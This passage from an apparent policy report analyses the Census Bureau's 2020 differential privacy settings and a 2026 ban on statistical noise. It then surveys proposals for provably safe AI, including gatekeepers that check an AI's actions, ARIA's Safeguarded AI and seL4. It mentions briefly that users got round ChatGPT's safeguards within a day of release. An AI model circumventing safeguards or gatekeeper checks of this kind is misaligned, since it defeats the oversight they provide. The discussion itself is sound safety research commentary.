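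The first figure is not directly comparable with the later ones. The 2019 system used two-sided geometric noise, so an ε of 6 strictly limited the change in an attacker's odds to a factor of about 400. The final system used Gaussian noise, and the Bureau got 19.61 by converting from ρ. If the Bureau used the same δ and conversion in April and June 2021, it raised ρ about 2.3-fold between those months, which would have reduced the noise by about a third.

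Good evidence suggests that the Bureau was responding to its users. Each increase in the privacy-loss budget for the redistricting data followed comments that identified large errors in important figures, and users acknowledged that the data had improved. The Bureau would have been harder to defend if it had asked for criticism and then kept its original setting.

But part of the increase compensated for the Bureau's own earlier decision. Before building the system, it had decided to output a list of individual records, mainly because it lacked the time and money to rewrite its other software. That format made much of the post-processing necessary, and most complaints about quality concerned the effects of that processing. According to boyd and Sarathy, the Bureau chose a larger privacy-loss budget than most people had expected partly to limit those effects. It therefore gave up some privacy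 to keep an old production system running, and few of the people it consulted would have known about this trade.

The pressure also came mainly from people who wanted more accuracy. A demographer could show the Bureau a table with an absurd number in it, but nobody could point to a person whom a higher ε would expose. Specialists in differential privacy wouldn't fully endorse a system they lacked the information to evaluate. Most privacy organisations stayed out of the argument, partly because they knew how much minority communities depended on accurate data.

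A firm limit on total privacy loss would have given the committee a reason to refuse further increases. The theory calls for an agency to set the total first and then divide it, but the committee never set one for the full range of 2020 products. In November 2020 Michael Hawes, the Bureau's senior adviser on data access and privacy, said in the American Statistical Association's *Q&A with Michael Hawes* (2020) that the committee was still discussing what would count as sufficient protection. The redistricting data came first because they had a legal deadline, so their users got their share before the Bureau had decided how much would be left for everyone else.

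The Bureau therefore chose the final setting in response to concerns about accuracy, and it could connect each increase to a complaint. The level of privacy looks more like whatever remained once the complaints had become tolerable. The final figure of 19.61 isn't necessarily wrong, but it is hard to say why 15 or 25 would have been worse.

### Did the committee have the right to choose?

People might accept the committee's decision because the law gave it the power to decide, because it knew most about the subject, because it had listened, or because they could tolerate the result. The Bureau did much better on some of these grounds than on others.

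The Bureau's legal position was the strongest. Congress had required confidentiality without defining when a person "can be identified", so the Bureau had to interpret the phrase. The constitutional requirement of an actual count applies to the state totals used to divide seats in the House, which the Bureau left exact. Still, the power to protect confidentiality is a rather weak basis for deciding whether towns or tribes get the more accurate figures. The committee also exercised that power within a department that could overrule it.

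The Bureau had some of the world's best experts at calculating the tradeoff, though Garfinkel and colleagues describe a shortage of qualified staff in the early years. It knew less about how people used its products. It had overlooked the communities that cut across the hierarchy, and it had no algorithm ready for tables that combine people with their households, such as the number of children in each type of family. Local governments rely on those tables to plan services. More expertise would have helped with both problems, but the committee could not have used it to determine how much a reservation's count should matter compared with a city's.

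Consultation is harder to judge. The Bureau held many meetings and changed the system because of them. But the comment periods were short and frequent, many users with few resources couldn't meet the deadlines, and others never heard about them. The Bureau also made most of its cuts to the published tables without asking. Above all, it had already decided to use differential privacy when it consulted people about how to apply it. Critics could ask for a higher ε but had no comparable opportunity to argue for a different method.

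The process plainly failed to win acceptance, at least among organised data users. Hundreds of them signed an early letter of protest, and many left the 2019 workshop angry. Whether the public accepted the setting is unknown. The Bureau heard mostly from people who wanted accurate data. A family that shares a flat with more people than its lease allows has an obvious interest in confidentiality, but it is unlikely to attend a workshop in Washington. The data users' anger is therefore poor evidence of what the other 331 million people would have chosen.

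### A disagreement about what the census is

The Bureau responded to the anger with more webinars, newsletters and test files, and relations got worse. Boyd and Sarathy try to explain why. One of them had spent four years studying people involved in the census and conducted 47 interviews on this subject. They showed drafts to 54 people on different sides of the dispute and revised the paper in response.

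Boyd and Sarathy conclude that the two sides disagreed about what census data are. The Bureau's scientists regarded the data as estimates, with errors from missed households, guessed answers and deliberate alteration. Many users regarded the published figures as a count. They knew it was imperfect, but they had worked with it successfully and trusted the Bureau. Boyd and Sarathy call this shared picture of objective, neutral numbers a "statistical imaginary". It was useful because it helped people accept the census as a fair basis for dividing power and money.

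The demonstration data brought the two views into conflict. The Bureau made the data from the confidential 2010 file, which it regarded as the best available record, but outsiders could compare them only with the published 2010 tables, which the Bureau had already altered by swapping. When users reported large differences, the Bureau replied that they were measuring against distorted data. This was accurate, but many users had never known about the distortion. Several described the reply to the researchers as a kind of bait-and-switch, since the Bureau was defending its new method by pointing out errors in figures it had long asked them to trust.

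On this account, people had accepted swapping because the Bureau kept its parameters secret. Several Bureau executives told boyd and Sarathy that the leaders of the 2010 census had already worried that the published data might be vulnerable, but had kept the old method anyway. Differential privacy let the Bureau publish the amount of noise, which also revealed that earlier data had contained noise. The Bureau expected this openness to earn trust, but it gave opponents something precise to object to, and some officials began to wonder whether transparency was being used against them.

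This explains the bitterness well, and also why further explanation didn't help. But not every objection came from attachment to an illusion. A county planner can know that the census contains errors and still object when the Bureau adds more. In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) respond to boyd and Sarathy's criticism of their redistricting study by defending their comparison as an evaluation of policy. They have a good point about total populations, for which the published figures were a fair benchmark.

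Some users also rejected the premise that the old method had failed. Nobody outside the Bureau was known to have identified anyone from the 2010 tables, and the public had not pressed for a change as it had for lower costs or smaller undercounts. The Bureau's executives at first said that the simulated attack did not show a major risk to the public, yet they also cited it as a strong reason to abandon swapping. The Bureau released the full description of the attack only in 2023, two years after it published the redistricting data. Until then, critics had only presentations and court statements to respond to.

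Later evidence supports the Bureau for a small but substantial group of people whose race the attack inferred correctly. But the critics are still right about the process, because the Bureau committed itself before it let people examine the evidence of the privacy risk. An agency that wants people to accept worse data in return for protection should let them examine the evidence first.

### What the Bureau and its reviewers learned

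*Implementing Differential Privacy* (Hawes, 2020) offered the Census Bureau's early lessons from the 2020 census, seven in all, to other statistical agencies and to companies. Hawes published it in April 2020, more than a year before the committee set the redistricting budget. He treated how to balance privacy against accuracy, and which uses to prioritise, as questions that the change to differential privacy had raised. At a public event that year, summarised in Amstat News' *Privacy Day Webinar 2020*, he also called the tradeoff a legal and policy decision.

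Abowd advised others that a company with a new product can ask who its most important users are and design for them, because nobody yet depends on an older version. The Bureau had to satisfy people who had used its tables for decades. Abowd and Hawes later acknowledged that the Bureau had underestimated how hard it would be to communicate with these users.

The National Academies panel was considerably harsher. It criticised the Bureau for adopting an untested method late in its planning, without a backup, and for continuing when serious problems appeared. The panel supported the aim of stronger protection and took no position on whether differential privacy is suitable in general. Other major changes to the census had gone through long trials. The Bureau had tested postal census forms for several decades before using them for most households in 1970.

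The drawbacks of the new method were easy to see. After the 2010 census, the Bureau released its main file of demographic and housing tables by August 2011. The 2020 file came out in May 2023, just over three years after the count. The number of tables that gave figures for single blocks fell from 73 to 36. The pandemic had delayed the first results, but the panel blamed the later delays mainly on the change of method.

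The panel also doubted that such high values of ε provided much protection. If this criticism rests only on the size of ε, it is the panel's weakest, because the published figure greatly overstated what a typical attacker could gain. It is fairer to criticize the Bureau's explanation, which did not give users an understandable measure of how much each increase in ε added to the risk.

For 2030, the panel recommended that the Bureau:

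- treat disclosure risk as a matter of degree, and recognise that some answers are more sensitive than others
- publish exact population totals for every government, however small, and for school districts and similar areas
- test its methods with users early enough to have a complete plan by 2027 or 2028
- support legal penalties for data users who deliberately and harmfully disclose confidential information

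These recommendations also favour some interests over others. Exact totals would help small governments a great deal, but any formal guarantee would need tens of thousands of additional exceptions. A neighbour could list every resident of a village of 60 to exploit its exact total, which nobody could do for a whole state. Penalties for misuse would shift part of the protection from mathematics to the courts, which can punish an attacker only if somebody finds out about the attack.

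The panel regards confidentiality as a means to good statistics, because people answer more willingly when they trust the agency. Many of the Bureau's staff regard it as a promise they have to keep even when it makes the statistics worse. A body that holds the panel's view will usually choose a larger ε than one that holds the staff's, even if both agree on the calculations.

One of the researchers, danah boyd, returned to those staff in her 2026 book *Data Are Made, Not Found*, whose subtitle calls them "the Civil Servants Who Saved the US Census". In *Counted*, the transcript of a Harvard panel on preserving census data and access to them, Hardy (2026) describes the book as the story of civil servants who produce the census increasingly under duress. This view of the officials is much warmer than that of the National Academies, which had faulted them for pressing on. Both judgements can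 be right, since people can work devotedly under pressure and still start too late.

The Bureau was already trading accuracy for privacy when it used swapping, but Garfinkel and colleagues recall that only a small group of specialists knew the methods and settings. For three decades, most of the people who later objected to the committee's choice of ε had not known that specialists were deciding how much accuracy to give up.

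## Whether a guarantee survives political change

On June 4, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick banned random noise altogether, which took the choice of ε away from the Bureau's committee. The theorem behind the 2020 system is still true, but if an official stops an agency from using the method, the theorem does not protect anyone whose answers the agency collects afterwards.

Nobody can remove the noise from the published 2020 census tables, so the people who answered keep the protection it gives them. Their overall protection also depends on what the Bureau publishes later, because privacy losses add up over everything an agency publishes from the same responses. If the Bureau made a new table from the confidential 2020 file and protected it only by grouping categories together, the new figures would have no noise. No finite ρ would then cover the old and new tables together unless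 the Bureau listed the new figures as further exceptions.

### Two lawsuits that never reached the main question

Alabama, a member of Congress and two voters brought the first legal challenge in March 2021. They asked a federal court to block the new method before the Bureau released the redistricting data. A larger ε would not have satisfied them, because in their view "the application of differential privacy itself—no matter the epsilon—is unlawful".

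Three judges refused on June 29 without deciding whether that was right. Their *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2021) relies on a 1997 law that lets residents, members of Congress and either House, but not states, challenge the statistical methods used in a census. The voters and the congressman qualified, but they couldn't show that the noise would harm them because the Bureau hadn't released any data yet. The judges added that the noise might even strengthen some people's votes, since the plaintiffs' own expert had found that small populations grew in the test files.

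The plaintiffs also complained that the Bureau had ignored required procedures when it adopted the method. Any such injury had already happened, but the plaintiffs had waited 27 months after the Bureau's formal plan of December 2018, and the judges thought this was too long to wait before asking for urgent help.

The judges let the procedural claims go ahead and said that the individual plaintiffs might well return once the data were out, as TribLive's *Census Bureau dodges challenge to controversial privacy tool* reported. But Alabama dropped the case on September 9, 2021, four weeks after the Bureau published the data, according to the American Redistricting Project.

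In 2022 the Bureau itself made the next retreat, pausing its plan to use differential privacy for the American Community Survey because the science was not ready for a survey with so many questions. This yearly survey, which covers income, commuting, schooling and much else, kept its older protections, including swapping.

In September 2025, two groups of young Republicans in Florida sued over the 2020 census, and Congressman Byron Donalds later joined them. Their lawyers came from America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, now President Trump's deputy chief of staff. The plaintiffs challenged both differential privacy and imputation, which estimates how many people live at an address when the Bureau can't get an answer there. According to Millennium Post's *The legal challenges*, they want revised 2020 figures and a 2030 census without either method.

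The Department of Commerce, under the same secretary who later banned noise, filed a brief against the plaintiffs in December 2025, according to Loyola Law School's record of the case, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The court dismissed the suit on February 3, 2026, because the plaintiffs had missed the deadline. Two weeks later they filed a new complaint that focused on imputation, and the court dismissed it in July for lack of standing.

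The judges' second ground in July was that a four-year limit had started in April 2021, when the Bureau reported the state totals, and the plaintiffs had missed it by less than five months. The plaintiffs' appeal to the Supreme Court, the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), argues that the limit for suits against the federal government is six years. It also quotes a dissenting judge, who called the combined effect of the rulings "a legal and temporal trap" because people can't prove harm if they sue before the figures appear, but may be too late if they wait for proof.

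Somebody could have sued over the privacy noise between August 2021 and the spring of 2025, but Alabama dropped its case just as that period began. No court has therefore decided whether the census law permits differential privacy. A ruling in the Bureau's favour would have shown that the Bureau could legally use the method, but would not have required the department to allow it.

### The claim about House seats

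The Florida suit concerned the state totals that determine House seats, as did the accusation that made differential privacy famous. In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Lutnick that noise had caused errors in the census that deprived Republicans of seats. In a post on the subject, he blamed the Biden administration for a "shady 'privacy' formula" and said that the census had miscounted 14 states. The post had more than 8.5 million views, according to Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site.

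The noise cannot have moved a seat at any ε, because the state totals were invariants and carried none.

The number 14 has a basis in the Bureau's own follow-up survey, which found statistically significant overcounts in eight states and undercounts in six. The Bureau estimated that the census had missed 3.48 per cent of Floridians, or about 760,000 people, and the Florida plaintiffs say that their state fell short of another seat by 171,561. Errors that large could affect the number of seats a state gets, but they arose in the counting, before the Bureau added any noise, so a different method of disclosure avoidance would not have corrected them.

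Banks was also mostly wrong about which administration was responsible. WIND's *Young Republicans challenge 2020 census results as part of wider GOP attack* points out that officials chose these methods during Trump's first term. The Bureau did settle the final ε under Biden, in June 2021.

A weaker version of the accusation concerns the districts within each state. The noise did change the figures there, and Kenny and colleagues had found that precincts with a mix of races or parties tended to lose population in the noisier test files. But that effect has no obvious partisan direction. Steven Ruggles, who had disputed the Bureau's simulated attack and criticised the new system, told Talking Points Memo that after years of tests he was satisfied the noise was too small to harm the data. He thought it very implausible that the noise could ever affect a district where minorities are the majority.

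### The terms of the order

The Department of Commerce defined and ranked three kinds of disclosure avoidance in Department Administrative Order 216-26. The preferred method for every product is now coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping categories or giving ranges. The Census Bureau may use suppression only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. It may not use noise infusion at all. The same rules apply to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the department's other statistical agency.

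Lutnick cited general statutes on running a government department as his authority for the order. The order must not conflict with any statute, and it names the census law as one such limit, so the duty to keep answers confidential remains in force. Before publishing each product, the Bureau must now evaluate the applicable laws with the department's lawyers.

Noise infusion means "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries", according to the order. Swapping adds no random values to anything; it moves real ones from place to place. But in the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, officials interpret the term to include swapping and synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble the real ones. They explained the boundary further at a statistics conference in August, as Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) recount in *How Will Methodology Restrictions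 Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*

| Method | Does it have a formal guarantee? | Status under the Bureau's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes | Barred |
| Swapping, as in 2010 | The Bureau had no proof when it used it | Barred |
| Synthetic data | Depends on how the agency makes them | Barred as a final product, with some exceptions |
| Random sampling of records, random rounding | Only with a large δ | Permitted |
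| Coarsening | No | Preferred |
| Suppression | Only against attackers with no other information | Last resort |

The department banned swapping as well as the 2020 method, even though swapping had no proof behind it. If the proof or the published ε had been the whole problem, the department could have returned to swapping, which the Bureau had used for three censuses. Most critics of the 2020 system would have been content with that.

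The boundary is also hard to justify technically. Officials said random methods remain acceptable if they leave the underlying records intact. TopDown is barred, yet it also left the confidential records intact, since it added its noise to tallies made from them. With random rounding, an agency might publish a count of 4 as 5 four times in five and as 0 otherwise, so a reader can't know the true count from that figure either.

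### What rounding does instead

Rounding protects people differently from noise. Suppose the Bureau rounds the count of yes answers in the block of ten to the nearest 5. The attacker knows that three of the other nine residents said yes, so the true count is 3 or 4. Both round to 5, so the attacker learns nothing about the tenth resident. Here, rounding protects that resident better than the noise did.

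But if only two of the nine had said yes, the true count would be 2 or 3. The Bureau would publish 2 as 0 and 3 as 5, so the attacker would learn the tenth answer for certain. In any one table, rounding protects most people completely but gives a few no protection, so no finite ε describes its protection. Each additional table gives the attacker another chance to find a count on a rounding boundary.

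Rounding has the advantage of limiting the error in a way that users can understand without studying statistics. A published 5 always means a true count from 3 to 7, whereas the noisy count in the earlier example was within two of the truth only five times in six.

Rounding can be much less accurate than noise for totals. If a hundred blocks have two yes answers each, every block's count rounds to 0, so a user who adds them up gets 0 instead of 200. With the noise, the typical error in that total would have been 20. The Bureau could publish a separate rounded total for the whole area, but not for every area that someone might put together from blocks, as people do when they draw districts. The Association of Public Data Users argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.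 That is true of many totals, though not of every individual count.

### The department's reasons and the objections

The department gave accuracy as its primary objective in the order. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokeswoman, said in MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the department's products. The reporter asked for examples but did not receive any.

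George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, and his deputy Michael Lachanski gave a fuller account at the August conference. They said that noise changes the published figures in ways that are difficult to explain to users. They described the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality as a policy question, and said the department had now put accuracy first. The Bureau's own scientists had similarly called the choice of ε a social choice. An elected government has a good claim to make such a choice, arguably a better claim than a committee of civil servants.

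Several people in the audience accepted that but still objected. They thought a secretary may decide that accuracy matters more than confidentiality, but that the best way to achieve accuracy is a technical question. If the Bureau had been told to make town counts twice as accurate, its staff could have looked for the method that did so with the least loss of privacy. The ban ruled out some methods before anyone compared them. Jarosz and colleagues report that the officials supported the policy with anecdotes but no substantial research.

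Cook said that the Bureau still interprets the census law as it did before, and that the law forbids publishing anything that permits re-identification, including by reconstruction. So the Bureau still recognizes the danger that led it to give up swapping. Because it has the same legal duty but fewer methods for meeting it, it has to publish less detail or accept a higher risk of re-identification.

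Officials confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets, according to attendees' notes from the session described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Small places could lose the most, because a few unusual residents are easy to identify there. The Association of Public Data Users points to Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. The remedy offered is to let approved researchers work with confidential data in secure centres, but a rural school board is unlikely to have the staff or money to use them.

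The department also issued the order without consulting the public. Administrative orders are internal directives, so it did not have to publish a draft or invite comments. Data users had complained that the 2019 to 2021 consultation came after the Bureau had chosen its method, but they could still influence the settings. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned whether the department had consulted enough experts and had enough technical evidence.

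Some people who disliked the 2020 system also oppose the ban. The Association of Public Data Users says that critics of that system have expressed deep concerns about the order. In September, a letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for delays. Its signatories included IPUMS, the population database that Ruggles directs, and the American Statistical Association, which had published users' worries about the 2020 test data. Their position is consistent, since someone who wanted less noise in the figures for small places gains nothing if the Bureau stops publishing them.

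### Effects up to November 2026

The order first affected the American Community Survey, even though the survey had never adopted differential privacy. On August 4 the Bureau indefinitely postponed the survey's 2025 one-year estimates, then released them on October 29, about six weeks later than usual. The standard estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set covers places with at least 20,000, so they should be among the easier estimates to protect.

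The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. The Bureau normally publishes them in December. Donna Daily, the survey's long-time head, left on November 13, and a later Talking Points Memo article reported that the Bureau's calendar had no date for the estimates. Some of the article's sources attributed her departure to a clash with political appointees over the order, and others to more general tension. Because the estimates combine five years of responses, noise will disappear from them gradually, and the set for 2029 will be the first without any.

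Among other products, most economic indicators already relied on suppression and will hardly change, but the Bureau is looking for alternatives for County Business Patterns, its local statistics on businesses.

The order upset plans for the 2030 census that had assumed noise would be used. The last redistricting file without noise or swapping dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block-level figures for only some areas. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects the Bureau to redesign the 2030 file completely and thinks most map-drawers would find the result unusable.

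The Bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027. It intends to start from a simulated census file that outsiders can also see, so that they can compare the protected figures with the unprotected ones, which they could not do in 2019.

The Bureau may have much less to protect in the 2030 census. On September 10 it proposed rules that would exclude many noncitizens from the count used to divide House seats and bar questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Comments close on November 2, according to Samoa News' *U.S. Census proposals threaten data equity in U.S. territories* (2026). Jarosz and colleagues found that leaked planning documents cite the noise ban as a reason for dropping the questions. The 2020 redistricting data had 2,016 combinations of characteristics for each block, and without race and Hispanic origin there would be 16. Blocks would be far easier to protect,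 but their figures would no longer help courts judge whether a map weakens a minority's votes. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Co-Leads Multistate Fight Against Trump Administration's Threats* (2026), a coalition of 24 attorneys general and two governors calls the exclusion of noncitizens unlawful and says that states need race data to enforce anti-discrimination laws.

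### Why the ban happened

Officials say the department banned noise because it was too hard to explain, and the Bureau had certainly explained it badly. Ruggles's change of mind suggests that evidence could persuade an informed critic. But the most influential accusation spread even though one sentence was enough to refute it, and five years after the Bureau had announced that it would publish the state totals without noise. The department also left random rounding available, which is no easier to explain than noise. A survey could test the officials' account by asking data users and officials about the ban before and after a clear explanation of the 2020 system. If most of those who understood the system still wanted to ban noise, better communication would not have prevented the ban.

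Another possibility is that people could see the errors the noise caused but not the harm it prevented. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues that errors in the new figures were too visible to ignore and made people angry. This explains fairly well why the method had so few defenders outside the profession, but not why the ban came in 2026, five years after complaints peaked and after map-drawers across the country had already used the data.

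Coarsening also has a visible drawback, missing tables, and more than 100 organisations protested within a month of the first delay. If visible drawbacks drive policy, the department should come under growing pressure to relax the order, especially once rural counties see the 2027 demonstration data.

The ban happened easily because the method's legal position was weak. Congress had required confidentiality but had never mentioned differential privacy. The Bureau had adopted it by internal decision, so a secretary could remove it the same way. Noise has so far survived only where the Bureau had promised it to another party. The Bureau's statistics on where people work draw on state unemployment insurance records, and its agreements with 12 states require noise. It will keep adding noise to those statistics until it and the states renegotiate.

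Internal rules against political interference were no stronger. When Lutnick signed the order in June, the department's scientific integrity policy barred officials from interfering in statistical work without scientific justification. The ban may or may not have violated that policy, but the policy did not prevent it. The department removed that language on August 19, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. A federal regulation still requires statistical agencies to be free from undue influence and the appearance of it. A lawsuit under that regulation, or under the confidentiality law if a coarsened table exposed someone, would show whether the law protects the Bureau's choice of methods. The order is vulnerable too, because a new secretary could revoke it before the 2030 count.

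Legal weakness made the ban possible but doesn't explain why anyone wanted it. Many critics see a partisan motive. In August 2025 the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, claimed in a report that differential privacy favoured Democrats and asked the Commerce Department to ban it. Vought now directs the Office of Management and Budget, and Bureau officials said in August that this office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. The ban came ten months after the report, in the same year as the proposals to change who counts towards House seats, which have a plainer political purpose.

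Bureau officials deny any political aim. The ban would be a strange way to pursue one, since removing noise can't move a House seat and rural areas, where Republicans are strong, stand to lose the most data. But people who believed the false claim about House seats could still have acted on it. The timing and origin of the demand fit a partisan explanation better than the others, but both are circumstantial evidence.

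The department's records could provide more direct evidence. The official reason would look much stronger if they showed that staff had compared noise with coarsening and found coarsening more accurate for important uses, and weaker if they showed that the decision came before the reasons. A later Democratic administration's decision on the ban would also be informative, because its officials would have nothing to gain from the claim about House seats but might still keep the ban because users prefer figures without noise.

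## What proposals for provably safe AI promise

Computer scientists have also proposed formal guarantees against harm from AI systems in the wider world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that ChatGPT was tested for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Testers can find failures, but they can't show that none are left. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood structures better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade.

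The comparison is a good argument for better theory but a weaker one for proof in particular, because bridge builders also rely on safety margins, load tests and inspections.

### Four kinds of assurance

People use "guarantee" for claims that differ greatly in what they assert and in what would disprove them.

| Kind of assurance | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A stated property follows from stated definitions and assumptions | A mistake in the reasoning |
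| Quantified risk bound | Under stated conditions, the probability of a stated harm is at most some number | Harm that occurs clearly more often than the number allows |
| Safety case | The evidence as a whole supports the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A gap in the argument, or new evidence against one of its steps |
| Audit | An independent examiner compared a company or system with a standard and reported the result | Evidence that the examiner missed or misreported a breach |

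Suppose a robot injures somebody. If the accident happened because one of the assumptions in its safety proof was false, the proof is still valid, but it didn't protect the injured person. A single accident doesn't disprove a bound of one accident in a million trips. A safety case would probably have to be rewritten. An audit that found the company had followed a standard may still be correct, because the standard may have been too weak.

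Risk bounds are also easy to overstate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing a million without one. The company would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of the lower rate. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the old record would then no longer apply.

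The four kinds can be combined. A safety case might cite a proof about one component, a risk bound for another, and an audit to show that the company built the system it described.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three parts. A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates how the parts fit together.

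The safety specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about. For the robot, it could be "never touch a person while moving". The world model describes mathematically how the robot's actions affect its surroundings. Suppose that in this model the robot travels at 2 metres a second and can stop in half a second, and people move at no more than 3 metres a second. The verifier must show that the robot's control program meets the specification in every situation the model allows. If the program brakes whenever anyone comes within 2.5 metres, the proof is easy. The robot covers half a metre while it stops and a person covers at most 1.5 metres, so at least half a metre is left between them.

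If a cyclist enters the warehouse at 6 metres a second, they will cover 3 metres in the time the robot needs to stop, so the two can collide while the robot is still moving. This can happen because the world model was wrong about the warehouse, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked.

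| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
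| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that hunts for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines "guaranteed safe" more broadly than "proved safe". It accepts only verifiers at level 8 or above, but a level 8 verifier is still a form of testing, with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. The definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation, which may provide little assurance about a system that is about to be deployed.

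The framework is closer to practical use for some tasks than for others. One proposed example is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, where the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. Programmers can already do this for some simple programs. Another example is a medical adviser whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. This describes what a good doctor does, but nobody has turned it into a formula that a verifier could use.

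### The stronger proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want proof as a condition of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They argue that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. This is close to true by definition if "guarantee" means proof, but the claim that people should not settle for less needs defending.

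Under their proposal, an AI can be required to prove that each action it recommends meets the requirements people have set. A checking program refuses any action whose proof fails, so nobody has to understand the AI itself. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people would need to trust only those lines and the requirements.

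Tegmark and Omohundro also want to extend the proofs to physical hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware's physics. They would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering, then combine these into larger systems. Early products might include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set date.

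However, physics alone would not settle every safety question. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Someone has to measure those facts, and if the measurements are wrong, the proof's conclusion may be wrong too.

### A change of course at ARIA

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of these ideas covered in this report. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs the programme, which David Dalrymple designed. In early 2024, the plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

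By late 2025 Dalrymple had changed the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. The programme had been about to give one organisation £18 million to develop specialised machine learning. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply much of the same ability, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme. In January 2026 Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

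The current director, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million has gone to open-source tools that let groups of AI agents write software and proofs together. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

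ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million and invites proposals every quarter for security software "backed by machine-checked proofs", with the assumptions and expected attacks clearly stated. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks the result. This is considerably narrower than the earlier goal of a gatekeeper for every powerful AI system, but it should produce evidence much sooner.

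### Two proofs that exist

The best-known precedent for such software is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had proved its code correct, meaning that it always does what its formal specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common flaws.

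The kernel was small, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Writing it took roughly two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including time spent building tools. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but not the need to trust the hardware.

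The seL4 kernel was later among the verified components that held up when professional attackers tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But such proofs are rare because they take so much work. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines per person-year, proving a million lines of code would take some 2,300 person-years. That estimate may be too low, because Ammann observes that the effort has tended to scale poorly with system size. She is betting that AI will greatly reduce this work.

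Google has proved a privacy guarantee for a language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy. At each training step, the method limits how far any one piece of text can move the model's parameters, then adds random noise. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2, which means that one piece of text can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

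The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. It is not a person. Somebody who wrote a long article, or whose address appears on many web pages, may be in many sequences. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) raises the same problem for models that protect single sentences, although the formula it prints for converting to persons divides ε by the number of sentences when it should multiply. For somebody who appears in *k* sequences, the standard conversion is

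$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

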